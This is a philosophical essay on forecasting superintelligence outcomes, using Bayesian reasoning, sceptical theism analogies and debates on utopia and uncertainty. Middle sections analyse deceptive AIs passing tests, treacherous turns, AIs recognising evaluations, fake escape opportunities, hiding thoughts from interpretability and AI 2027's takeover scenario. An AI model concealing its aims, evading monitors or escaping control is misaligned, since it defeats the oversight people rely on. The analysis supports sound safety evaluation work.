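Lovering considers a principled distinction theists might draw, that people can't predict God when the answer depends on what is good all things considered. But Collins's argument depends on that too, since intelligent life might be good in itself and still lead to something worse. *Taking the narrow way* (2015), a reply to Lovering, accepts that these arguments depend on claims about what God would do but denies that the consequences for theism are as dire as Lovering suggests.

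His objection to Collins also applies to anyone who says that a superintelligence's reasons are beyond human understanding and then predicts that it will seize resources. The prediction assumes an ordinary reason, that resources help with most goals. If people can't understand the superintelligence's reasons, it might have one for leaving resources alone.

Anyone who expects kindness has the same problem, and a further one. Panchuk (2021) argues in *Has God Indeed Said?* that sceptical theists can't judge what a good God would or wouldn't command, and so can't dismiss apparent commands to be cruel. Similarly, if people trusted a superintelligence because its goodness surpassed their understanding, and it proposed letting a city starve, they couldn't object that a good being would never do that.

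A forecaster who expects a struggle for resources has a better reply. People can know that computers need energy without knowing what an AI values, because that need follows from physics rather than from the AI's aims. This is the kind of principled distinction Lovering asks for, but it supports no more than instrumental convergence does. It can't support a forecast of kindness, because kindness is an aim. It also can't show that the AI's aims leave no place for humans, which is another premise of the case for extinction. Optimists and pessimists therefore both need evidence about the AI's motives.

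### How much a clean record is worth

In *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*, Climenhaga argues that people who can't tell how probable the world's evils would be if God existed also can't tell how probable God's existence is given those evils, so they should be agnostics rather than theists. In *The Limits of Skeptical Theism*, Simek (2025) presents the argument using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence.

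The same rule applies to AI. Let *F* mean that an AI is well disposed towards people, and *G* that it has behaved well in every test. Then

P(F | G) = P(F) × P(G | F) / [P(F) × P(G | F) + P(not F) × P(G | not F)].

Suppose that before testing, a superintelligence has a 0.5 probability of being friendly. Someone who finds it wholly unintelligible can't estimate how likely it is to behave well if it is friendly, or how likely if it isn't, since a friendly AI might do terrible things for good reasons and a hostile one might do good things for bad reasons. If it behaves well in the test, the probability that it is friendly could therefore be anything from 0 to 1. This undermines confident predictions of extinction as much as those of utopia.

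The treacherous turn is a more limited doubt. If a well-disposed AI would certainly pass, P(G | F) is 1, and only the chance that an ill-disposed AI would pass is unknown. P(F | G) must then lie between 0.5 and 1, so passing can't make the AI look worse than it did before. The possibility of a treacherous turn is a reason to discount good results, but it isn't a reason to expect hostility. (There is one exception. If well-disposed AIs sometimes make mistakes and careful deceivers never do, a spotless record is slightly suspicious.)

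Now suppose that half of all ill-disposed AIs are skilled deceivers that always pass, while the other half pass each test only half the time. One passed test raises the probability that the AI is well disposed from 50% to about 57%. Ten passed tests raise it to just under 67%, and more tests can't raise it above that, because almost every ill-disposed AI still passing is a deceiver. If only one ill-disposed AI in a hundred were a skilled deceiver, enough passed tests could raise the probability to about 99%.

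The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes the same effect in astronomy. Sunrise and sunset rule out the theory that the Earth circles the Sun with the same side always facing it, but no number of sunrises counts against the theory that the Earth also spins.

When an AI has a clean record, someone who believes it is hostile can add that it is hiding its hostility. The entry's test for whether such an addition merely protects a theory from evidence is whether the original theory gives a reason to expect it. Concealment passes this test, since a hostile AI that can plan and wants to get out has a good reason to hide its hostility. But the claim that an AI is hostile and hiding it can't be more probable than the claim that it is hostile, so the case for hostility still needs separate support.

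### Behaviour that an AI cannot stage

One way to avoid Danaher's absurd conclusion is to distrust only behaviour that an AI could choose strategically. An AI can choose its behaviour strategically only if it can plan a deception, suspects that someone is watching and has something to gain from deceiving them. A thermostat meets none of these conditions, so its past performance is a good guide to how it will perform in future.

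In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that AI models sometimes recognise when people are testing them. A model can recognise a test without cheating on it, as honest students do in exams. But developers can no longer assume that behaviour in a test is a fair sample of behaviour elsewhere. This is another form of Bergmann's worry about samples.

Developers might respond by making tests harder to recognise, for example by offering an AI fake chances to escape. Suppose a hostile AI would gain 9 units of value from taking a real chance and lose 1 from taking a fake one. It will take any chance that it considers more than 10% likely to be real. If it can't tell real chances from fake ones and 80 in 100 are fake, it will try to escape and probably expose itself. If 99 in 100 are fake, it will refuse them all, including the real one. People would be safer for now but would have learned nothing about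 its motives. This protection would end once the AI had nothing to fear from being caught, which is when Bostrom expects it to turn on people.

Whether to believe an AI's account of its own goals is a similar question. Wielenberg (2025), in *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony*, argues that God's promises about the future are doubtful because of the amount of unexplained evil in the world and what he calls God's "track record of deception", not because of sceptical theism. By the same reasoning, a record of similar AIs lying when it suited them would be a good reason to ignore everything an AI reports, but the mere possibility that it is lying is a poor one. This suggests an answer to Danaher's question about standards, which is to weigh a scenario by the evidence that such things happen. However, a successful deceiver would have no record of its own, so people would have to rely on what they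 had learned from weaker or clumsier systems.

### Evidence from training and from inside the system

People can also learn about an AI without relying on how it behaves. The best reason to dismiss the idea that Watson was a hidden superintelligence comes from its design, not its performance on quiz shows. Its engineers knew how they had built it, and nothing in the design could have produced a mind capable of such a plot. The amount of computing power used to make an AI is also useful evidence, because the AI can't change it by acting stupid in a test.

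Knowledge of an AI's training can also change the starting probability in the calculation. If this knowledge justified 90% confidence that an AI was well disposed, and half of all ill-disposed AIs were skilled deceivers, a perfect record would raise the figure to about 95% instead of 67%. But the same training can produce different goals, as when an AI learned to go right instead of collecting a coin, so knowing the training can't establish the AI's goals. An AI that became deceptive partway through training could also behave well for the rest of it to keep its goals from changing.

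Inspecting an AI's internal workings might reveal a motive that its behaviour conceals. But in a passage Danaher quotes, Bostrom says a clever enough AI would realise that people might be monitoring its mind and would "adjust its thinking accordingly". He allows that there may be a brief period before the AI first thinks of deceiving anyone, a moment he calls the conception of deception. After that, he warns, the AI could quickly disguise its planning as some innocuous process.

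Hiding thoughts from an inspector is harder than choosing polite words, because the AI has to know what the inspector is looking for and control its own internal workings. A superintelligence might manage both, but the systems that come before it may not. The brief period Bostrom describes is a reason to start inspecting early and keep the records. The search for chess concepts inside AlphaZero shows that people can find meaningful patterns in a system more skilled than they are, at least when it isn't trying to hide them.

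Wykstra's condition also applies to inspections. A reassuring result is evidence only if a hostile AI would probably have produced a different one. Researchers can test whether an inspection meets this condition by training an AI to have a secret aim and asking colleagues who don't know the aim to find it. If they usually succeed, a clean inspection is some evidence that an AI has no hidden aim. This holds mainly for aims that resemble the planted ones, in AIs that are no better at concealing them.

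## Why good and bad futures are hard to imagine and to define

Even if people could be confident about an AI's aims, they would still have to work out what world those aims would produce and whether it would be good. The complaint that nobody can imagine life after superintelligence mixes three difficulties: picturing an outcome, judging how good it would be, and describing it precisely enough to check later whether it happened.

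A person can imagine a future, define it precisely, or judge its value without doing the other two. Most people can picture a happy family, but a statistician who wanted to count happy families would first need a definition. "The average person lives to 200" is precise, but it's hard to picture such a society or to know whether you would enjoy it. A forecast strictly needs only a precise statement, but anyone who forecasts utopia also has to judge value, because "utopia" means a very good world.

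### Why descriptions of utopia repel readers

In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, the writer Holden Karnofsky describes how he collected utopias from published works, added some of his own, and asked several hundred people to rate the most appealing ones. None averaged as high as 4 on a 5-point scale.

Karnofsky gives the example of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community whose members work four hours a day, eat well and spend the rest of their time on art, chess and tennis. Most of these features sound like improvements individually, but when he pictures the whole community, he sees fake smiles and feels a vague pressure not to complain.

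He thinks detailed utopias tend to sound dull, homogeneous and alien. They sound dull because people get much of their satisfaction, humour and friendship from facing difficulties together. They sound homogeneous because a writer can describe only a few ways of life, and each appeals to a small share of readers. They sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they can't easily name, so an invented world always seems to lack something.

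The highest-scoring description avoided detail. In it, people may do whatever they like as long as they don't interfere with others, everyone can afford what they want, and everyone feels happy and fulfilled. Karnofsky compares it to the philosopher Robert Nozick's proposed framework, in which anyone unhappy with their community can leave and start another. He concedes that such abstract visions are hard to picture and therefore not very compelling, and that adding detail brings back the original faults.

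A forecaster has a similar choice between a vague utopia and a detailed one. "Everyone is free and fulfilled" is too vague to check, and it assumes that freedom and wealth will make people happy, which is part of what readers doubt. But a detailed utopia almost certainly won't come about exactly as described, and fewer people would agree that it is a utopia.

The low ratings are weak evidence that a very good world is impossible, because they measure how outsiders react to a description rather than how well the residents live. Karnofsky suggests that a description of today's world would have sounded horrible to most people a thousand years ago. Yudkowsky goes further in *Eutopia is Scary* and imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin might agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky expects that he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. He thinks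 a successful future would disturb people today in the same way, because it would be better.

To test the idea, he tried to invent a better world that offended his own beliefs. In one part of it, people hide science textbooks and avoid discussing science in public, the way people avoid spoiling films, so that others can have the pleasure of discovery. He had always valued science as public knowledge, but he began to find this world attractive. He also warned against treating shock as a sign of progress, since the vast majority of possible changes would make things worse. If both wonderful and terrible futures would horrify a visitor, the visitor's horror is weak evidence of whether a future is good or bad.

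### Purpose when nothing needs doing

In *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom (2024) imagines a "solved world" where people have built superintelligence safely and used it well. No practical task requires human effort, and technology can reshape human nature.

In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom said it is easy to imagine one small improvement, such as a world without childhood leukaemia, but that after enough improvements the result stops being attractive. He compared this to plastic surgery, where removing a wart may help but a long series of operations may not. He thinks this is partly because people's goals depend on their present circumstances, so a very different life seems to belong to somebody else. He also compared practical needs, such as earning the rent, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts together.

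Hammerton's (2024) review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* explains the book's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do all the paid work, and people can turn to hobbies, friendship, sport and learning. In deep redundancy, even these activities lose their practical purpose. For example, tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept, and an AI could edit their brains to give them a skill without any study.

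Bostrom replies that lives in such a world could contain far more pleasure than people have ever known, and a richer experience of beauty and truth. He also suggests that people could give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer could more easily carry the ball to the hole, but wants to get it there with a club. In the same way, people could adopt goals that rule out asking an AI for help. The Independent reports another of his examples, making a gift by hand for someone you love, which a machine couldn't do for you even if it could make a better object.

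These replies may not satisfy someone who thinks a meaningful life has to make the world better. Hammerton notes that the philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds such a view. Bostrom suggests in response that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh one source of value against another, so readers can't tell whether great pleasure would make up for a loss of meaning. Two people could know every fact about a solved world and still disagree about whether it was a utopia.

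Utopia is hard to define as a world where everyone gets what they want, because some people's desires conflict. Bostrom mentions two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world, and no amount of wealth can satisfy both.

### Valuing a life that nobody has lived

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that some experiences can't be valued in advance even by the person who will have them. Her main example is a couple deciding whether to have a first child by thinking about what it would be like. The argument runs:

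1. To choose rationally, people need at least a rough value for each relevant outcome.
2. People who choose by what parenthood would be like for them need a value for that experience.
3. Nobody can know what having their own child is like before having one.
4. So they have no justified value for it, even a rough one.
5. So neither choice is rational if they make it on this basis.

Paul supports step 3 with Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived since birth in a black-and-white room. She learns what seeing red is like only when she first sees it, so she can't know beforehand whether it will delight or terrify her.

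Paul argues that rules for deciding under ignorance don't help. One such rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It doesn't require probabilities, but it requires comparing the outcomes, and someone who has never tasted Vegemite doesn't know how bad a bad experience of it would be.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it. She calls it personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be them, perhaps by replacing their deepest preferences. Having a child is often both, and living alongside a superintelligence might be too.

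Several philosophers reject step 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Elizabeth Harman argues that people learn something about parenthood from raising a much younger sibling or watching close friends become parents. Nathaniel Sharadin points out that people already know what it is like to be short of sleep and money. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that this kind of partial knowledge is often enough to assign credences to how desirable an experience will be.

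These objections are persuasive about parenthood, but they get weaker the less the new experience resembles earlier ones. According to the encyclopedia entry, they are least convincing for someone who gains or loses a whole sense. The more radical utopias involve changes at least that large. Lyreskog and McKeown argue that choosing rationally to enhance oneself may be impossible in principle.

### From a person to a civilisation

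Paul's argument covers only choices based on what the result would be like for the person choosing. Societies make many choices for moral reasons or because of the effects on others. A city can decide to build sewers because they will prevent deaths from cholera, even if nobody there knows what life without cholera is like. People can likewise value much of what they hope for from utopia, such as fewer early deaths and less hunger, without knowing what living there would be like.

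Paul also considers basing such choices on statistics. A woman who has always wanted children might decide against them because surveys show that parents are, on average, less satisfied. Paul finds this a bizarre way to make such a personal choice. It is normal for a government acting for millions of people to rely on averages, but there are none for life with a superintelligence, because no civilisation has lived with one and reported how it went.

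Changing values are a more serious problem for a civilisation than for a person. When a new parent's priorities change, childless friends can still say what they think of the change. If an AI altered everyone's preferences, there might be nobody left with the old ones to object. The AI could also make people love whatever world it created, so their approval would be poor evidence that the world was good. But judging the future only by today's values would repeat the mistake Franklin would probably make about the present. It would help to know whether people understood each change beforehand and could have refused or reversed it.

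Paul's argument is about values, while a forecaster often needs only probabilities. But the argument does apply to forecasts of "utopia" if the definition of utopia depends on how life feels to the people living in it.

### A simple ending with many possible routes

Extinction avoids most of these difficulties, because a world without people has no human life to imagine and the outcome is easy to state. But a forecaster still has to decide by what date humans must have died out, and whether heavily altered descendants would count as human. A reader's comment under *Varieties of Doom* predicts that unmodified humans won't be able to compete, leaving a choice between "weird transhumans or weird AI".

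The route to extinction is much harder to describe, and people often want a convincing story before they will take the outcome seriously. But stories are misleading guides to probability. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

which can't be greater than P(A). Every detail that might turn out false makes a story less likely.

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking professional forecasters in 1982 about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The typical estimate was about 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, even though two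 events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

The invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine by giving it a cause. People tend to judge how coherent a story is instead of how likely it is that all its parts will happen. Suppose an account of an AI takeover has six steps, each 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The whole account has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Adding four more such steps would make the story more detailed but reduce its probability to about 11%.

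Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of concluding that extinction is unlikely because a particular story about it is unlikely. If ten routes to extinction each had a 2% chance, and no two could happen together, extinction would have a 20% chance even though each route was unlikely. But anyone can invent ten routes, so a long list isn't evidence that each has a 2% chance. A new story should raise someone's estimate of the chance of extinction only if it reveals a plausible route they had overlooked or underrated.

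### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, tells this kind of story in great detail. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs take over more and more of its research. When staff find evidence that its most advanced AI, Agent-4, is working against them, a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

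In the "race" ending, the company continues because a Chinese rival is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, governments come to depend on it, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company restricts Agent-4, discovers its deception, and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and becomes enormously rich, but a small group of officials and executives controls the superintelligence.

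AI 2027 has two endings, which were not meant to be equally likely. The race ending was written first, as the continuation that seemed most plausible to the writers. The other ending starts from the same branching point and follows the path they judged most likely to leave humans in control, which required optimistic assumptions about how easy it would be to fix the AI's goals. They describe the work as an attempt at accurate prediction and recommend neither path.

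They also call their task impossible, and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They still think a scenario is useful, because writing out a full sequence of events exposes questions and connections people would otherwise miss, and because concrete predictions let others see later who was right. Both claims are sensible, and neither requires the full story to be probable. If the events before the branch had a 5% chance of happening as told, the two endings together could have at most a 5% chance. The remaining probability would belong to futures the scenario doesn't describe, some of which would also end in extinction or great prosperity.

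### Futures that are neither utopia nor extinction

In June 2025, Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, plotted possible paths for output per person on one chart in *Advances in AI Will Boost Productivity, Living Standards over Time*. One line rises steeply after a benign singularity, another falls to zero after extinction, and the lines between them show ordinary growth with or without a modest boost from AI. Wynne and Derr thought there was little empirical evidence for giving either extreme much weight.

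Output per person is easy to measure, but it's a poor measure of utopia or extinction. A dictator could rule a country with very high average output. And if nobody is alive, output per person is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

| Future | What happens | Where people may disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without control | Humans live comfortably, but AIs make every important decision. | Whether a good life requires governing oneself |
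| Lasting tyranny | A person or small group uses AI to rule permanently. | How much prosperity could make up for lost freedom |
| Great suffering | Enormous numbers of people, animals or digital minds suffer. | Whether happiness elsewhere could ever outweigh it |
| A wasteful rich world | Life is pleasant but falls far short of what was possible. | Whether missed opportunities count as losses |
| Replacement | Other minds take the place of humans. | Whether their lives matter as much as human lives |

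In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) focus mainly on the wasteful rich world. They use "Surviving" for the probability that we avoid a future of almost no value this century, and "Flourishing" for the expected value of the future if we avoid such a future. If the best achievable future is worth 1, Surviving is 0.8 and Flourishing is 0.1, then the future's expected value is about 0.08. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise it to 0.1, while doubling Flourishing would raise it to 0.16.

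Some writers argue that a world could look excellent to people today and still lose most of its possible value through a single moral error, such as mistreating digital minds. The size of the loss depends on how value adds up. If twice as many good lives are always twice as valuable, a civilisation that stays in one solar system may achieve a tiny fraction of what it could have achieved across the galaxy. The same civilisation may be close to the best possible if extra lives add less and less value.

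Futures in which other beings replace humans are the hardest to classify. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs scan and store the brains of some of the people they kill, and they breed human-like creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything the AIs do. Biological humans are almost entirely gone, but something descended from them remains. Few people would call that a good result, though people would disagree more if the successors were curious, affectionate and happy.

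On the total view, which is common, an outcome is better if it contains more well-being, whoever has it, so replacing humans with machines could be an improvement. On the simplest person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. The deaths of existing people would count against replacement, and creating happy successors would not offset them. Others think that human relationships and traditions matter in themselves, and that no amount of happiness among machines could make up for losing them.

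### The same facts and different probabilities of utopia

Because of these disagreements, two forecasters can expect the same events but give very different probabilities of utopia. In the invented example below, the first forecaster thinks a utopia must be run by humans, while the second counts any world where nearly all minds flourish.

| Outcome | Credence they share | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
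|---|---|---|---|
| Humans run a prosperous world | 25% | Utopia | Utopia |
| Humans flourish under AI rule | 30% | Not utopia | Utopia |
| Flourishing digital minds replace humans | 15% | Not utopia | Utopia |
| Tyranny or widespread suffering | 10% | Not utopia | Not utopia |
| Humans die out and no minds replace them | 20% | Not utopia | Not utopia |
| **Probability of utopia** | | **25%** | **70%** |

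More evidence about AI wouldn't close this gap, because they already agree about what will happen, including a 35% chance that biological humans die out. The second would regard only 20 percentage points of that as a catastrophe. If a survey asked each of them for the chance of an "extremely good" outcome, their answers would suggest a large disagreement about the future, even though they disagree only about values.

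Forecasters can avoid some of this confusion by giving probabilities for the events they describe and letting readers apply their own values. This approach works well for "humans die out" and fairly well for "humans can remove the AIs from power". It works badly for "flourishing digital minds", because there is no agreed way to tell whether a digital mind feels anything, even if it builds cities, writes music and reports that it is happy.

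## When a probability cannot be assigned, or only arbitrarily

Even a clearly defined outcome, such as human extinction, can have no probability that anyone can justify. Two economists described this problem in the 1920s and 1930s in their work on business and investment.

### Knight's uncertainty and Keynes's examples

The American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). People face risk when they know how often each outcome occurs in similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as with house fires. They face uncertainty when they don't know this, usually because the situation is too unusual to have similar cases to count. Nobody has records of civilisations that built a superintelligence, so what follows one is uncertain in Knight's sense.

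Knight thought that someone facing a single uncertain case still turns a judgement into a probability, such as "three chances in ten", and treats it like any other. When only one case is at stake, he wrote, people act the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable. But he added that sensible people rarely treat a case as completely isolated, because gains in other ventures can offset a loss. The only exception he saw was a decision that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake, and building a superintelligence may be such a decision for everyone.

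In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), John Maynard Keynes wrote that there was "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, the obsolescence of a new invention, or the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. These were his examples of real uncertainty. In the same sense, he considered the weather moderately uncertain, life expectancy only slightly uncertain, and roulette not uncertain.

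Keynes also thought that people must act anyway, so they behave as if they had done the calculation. They assume the future will resemble the present, current prices already reflect what is likely to happen, and the majority knows best. He warned that judgements with so little support can change suddenly and violently. AI forecasters use similar methods when they extend recent trends, consult prediction markets or average survey answers.

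His claim still allows for comparisons. Someone who cannot calculate the probability of war can still have good reason to think war more likely in 1937 than in 1927. If the same is true of superintelligence, people might be able to judge which outcomes are more likely without being able to put numbers on them.

### Whether a bet reveals a credence

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, answer that everyone already has a probability for such events. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the bets they would accept. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. If you would buy it for anything less than $30 and sell it for anything more, your degree of belief in rain is 0.3.

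The argument against refusing to give a number then runs:

1. Everybody has to act, and every action is a gamble on how things will turn out.
2. The odds at which a person stops accepting a gamble and starts refusing it reveal a credence.
3. So people who refuse to state a credence about superintelligence have one anyway.

The first step is hard to deny. A government that spends nothing on preparing for superintelligence has still made a choice, and that choice will look foolish if the danger turns out to be large. The second step is much weaker, because a single choice reveals only a limit on the probability. Someone who pays $20 for the rain ticket shows that she gives rain at least a 20% chance, but she might give it a much higher one. Another person might refuse to pay more than $10 for the ticket and also refuse to sell it for less than $80. That behaviour doesn't identify a single probability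 between 10% and 80%.

People's bets can also be inconsistent with any single credence. The economist Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example uses an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather bet against red than against blue, which suggests they think red is less likely. They seem to prefer bets whose odds they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions another explanation, that people suspect whoever offers the bet has an advantage.

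The same entry answers the objection that being undecided is the same in practice as finding two options equally good. Adding a dollar to one prize should settle the choice between two bets you find equally good, but it may leave you just as undecided between two bets you can't compare.

Extinction is also hard to bet on, because a ticket that pays $100 if humans die out is worthless even to someone who is sure they will. A pessimist could instead borrow money now and promise to repay twice as much if humanity survives. But the terms she accepts also depend on interest rates and on how eager she is to spend the money soon, so they are a poor measure of her beliefs.

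### Alexander's case for giving a number anyway

Scott Alexander, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, defends probabilities for one-off events without relying on bets. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he first argues that percentages are clearer than words like "unlikely". An expert who says people are "unlikely" to land on Mars by 2050 might mean 5% or 25%, and a space agency might plan differently for each.

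Alexander also argues that some numbers work better than others. Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, might give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and an oil trader who used their figures would do better in the long run than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander suggests that anyone who objects to calling such a number a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way.

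He answers the complaint that nobody knows enough to give a number by saying that a probability doesn't measure how much someone knows. He gives a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose two outcomes somebody has arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". He argues that someone with no knowledge at all about whether AI could destroy the world should also say 50%, and that people who find this absurd are drawing on things they do know, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

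Alexander's case for clear communication is good, and it applies to superintelligence as much as to Mars. But people can use a number to state an opinion clearly even when the opinion has little support. The forecasters' success is evidence about their judgement on questions that have since been answered, and this one hasn't been. He accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about impeachment.

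The claim that knowing nothing about an outcome makes its probability 50% is harder to defend. In the example of the unknown process, somebody assigned the labels arbitrarily and in secret, so "heads" could equally well have been the other outcome. That reasoning doesn't apply to "extinction" and "survival", because nobody could have swapped those labels.

### One half, one third or two fifths

If a forecaster applies the principle of indifference to extinction itself, the probability she gets depends on how she divides up the possibilities, just as it did when we counted an agent's options.

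| Possible outcomes, all equally likely | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| Extinction; survival | 1/2 |
| Extinction; bare survival; utopia | 1/3 |
| Deliberate extinction; accidental extinction; survival under human rule; survival under AI rule; survival under shared rule | 2/5 |

If bare survival means any survival that falls short of utopia, each list covers every possibility, and "extinction" means the same in all of them. Yet the probability of extinction changes from one list to another, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. Someone who divided extinction into ten causes and kept the three kinds of survival would get 10/13, or about 77%.

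Using measurements instead of categories doesn't help. Suppose we know only that an economy run by superintelligence would double in size every one to four years. If every doubling time in that range is equally likely, the chance that it is under two years is 1/3. But we could describe the same economy by the number of doublings per year, which must be between 1/4 and 1. A doubling time under two years means more than half a doubling per year. If every rate is equally likely, the chance of that is 2/3.

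According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jake Chandler uses this kind of case to argue that no single set of probabilities can express a complete suspension of judgement. A real example arises in climate science, where scientists can describe ice in clouds by how long it stays there or by how fast it falls, and spreading probability evenly over one measure spreads it unevenly over the other.

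The principle works well for a die because the faces are physically alike and there is an obvious way to count them. Jon Williamson, who defends a more sophisticated version of the principle, replies that the language we choose already contains some of our evidence. A biologist's categories, for example, reflect what biologists have learned about animals. Nobody has been able to learn which categories suit the world after superintelligence, so this reply does little to help forecasters choose between the lists.

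Ignorance alone therefore doesn't make extinction 50% likely, or exactly as likely as utopia.

### The hypothesis that nobody has thought of

All these lists assume that the forecaster has found the right categories, but some possibilities may not have occurred to anyone. Philosophers call this unawareness. It differs from ordinary uncertainty, in which a person has thought of all the possibilities but doesn't know which is true. Knight mentioned "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

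In 1862, the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated how long the Sun could have been shining from the energy sources known at the time. He thought it very unlikely that it had shone for as long as 500 million years, but allowed that there might be a source nobody knew about. That source, nuclear fusion, has kept the Sun shining for more than four billion years.

Forecasters can allow for unawareness by adding a catch-all hypothesis, which says that the truth is something not on their list. This makes the list complete, but it also makes it hard to update on new evidence. Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood for each hypothesis, meaning the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and nobody can work out that probability for a hypothesis that hasn't been stated.

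Suppose there are two theories about how an AI acquires its goals. One says that it adopts the goals its builders were rewarding, and the other says that it adopts some accidental substitute. We give each a probability of 0.4 and the catch-all 0.2. An experiment then produces a result with a likelihood of 0.5 under the first theory and 0.1 under the second. If *x* is its unknown likelihood under the catch-all, the new probability of the first theory is

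(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2*x*) = 0.2 / (0.24 + 0.2*x*).

| Likelihood under the catch-all | Intended goals | Accidental goals | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The first theory could therefore end up anywhere from 0.45 to 0.83. But it is five times as probable as the second in every row, so we can use the experiment to decide which theory to prefer, though not how far to trust either. The catch-all's starting probability of 0.2 is also a guess. If we allow it to be anything below 1 and divide the rest equally between the two theories, the first could end up anywhere from just above 0 to 0.83.

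Under reverse Bayesianism, a rule proposed by Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, the probabilities of the old hypotheses all shrink by the same proportion when somebody thinks of a new possibility. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue against this rule in "Belief Revision for Growing Awareness" (2021). In one of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you suspect an affair. Somebody then points out that the two may be planning your surprise party. This makes an affair less likely relative to the other old hypothesis, that they are just friends, so the two hypotheses don't shrink by the same proportion.

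Bostrom's treacherous turn can have a similar effect. Someone hearing of it for the first time should become less sure that a well-behaved AI is friendly, even if the AI has done nothing new. Forecasters who expect to think of more such possibilities have a reason to treat their present credences as provisional, although they can't tell whether the next possibility will raise or lower them.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who writes about the ethics of the far future, adds that people often understand a possibility only in broad terms. "AIs govern the world well", for instance, covers an enormous number of worlds that nobody has distinguished from one another. He thinks our estimates of such outcomes should often be so imprecise that we can't say which of two actions would have better consequences overall, a problem known as cluelessness.

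### Using a range of probabilities

One response is to give a range instead of a single number. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) illustrates the appeal of this with an example. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say whether the chance that the next object is toothpaste is 18%, 54% or 91%, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more reasonable.

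A range like this is an imprecise credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the opinion of a committee whose members each have exact probabilities. You count one outcome as more likely than another only if every member agrees. When evidence arrives, each member revises their probabilities in the usual way. People who favour imprecise credences think even a perfect reasoner would sometimes need them. They argue that such a reasoner, with the same evidence about the stranger's bag, would have no reason to choose 54% over 53%.

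Ranges can also distinguish good evidence from ignorance. If a coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, you might give heads on the next toss a probability of exactly 0.5. For a coin that nobody has tossed and that might have any bias, you might give a range from 0 to 1.

In reply, defenders of exact credences can give both coins 0.5 and represent the difference between them by how easily each number would change. If you start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, one head would raise your credence in another head from 0.5 to 0.67 for the untested coin, but only to about 0.505 for a coin that had already landed heads 50 times in 100 tosses. Similarly, a forecaster could give extinction a 30% chance and add that a single surprising experiment might halve or double it. This conveys much of what a range would, but it doesn't explain why she chose 30%.

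### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would never have an imprecise credence. He imagines someone who is offered two bets on a claim H, such as "it will rain tomorrow", one right after the other. She knows about both bets in advance, learns nothing new between them, and cares only about money.

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
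| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

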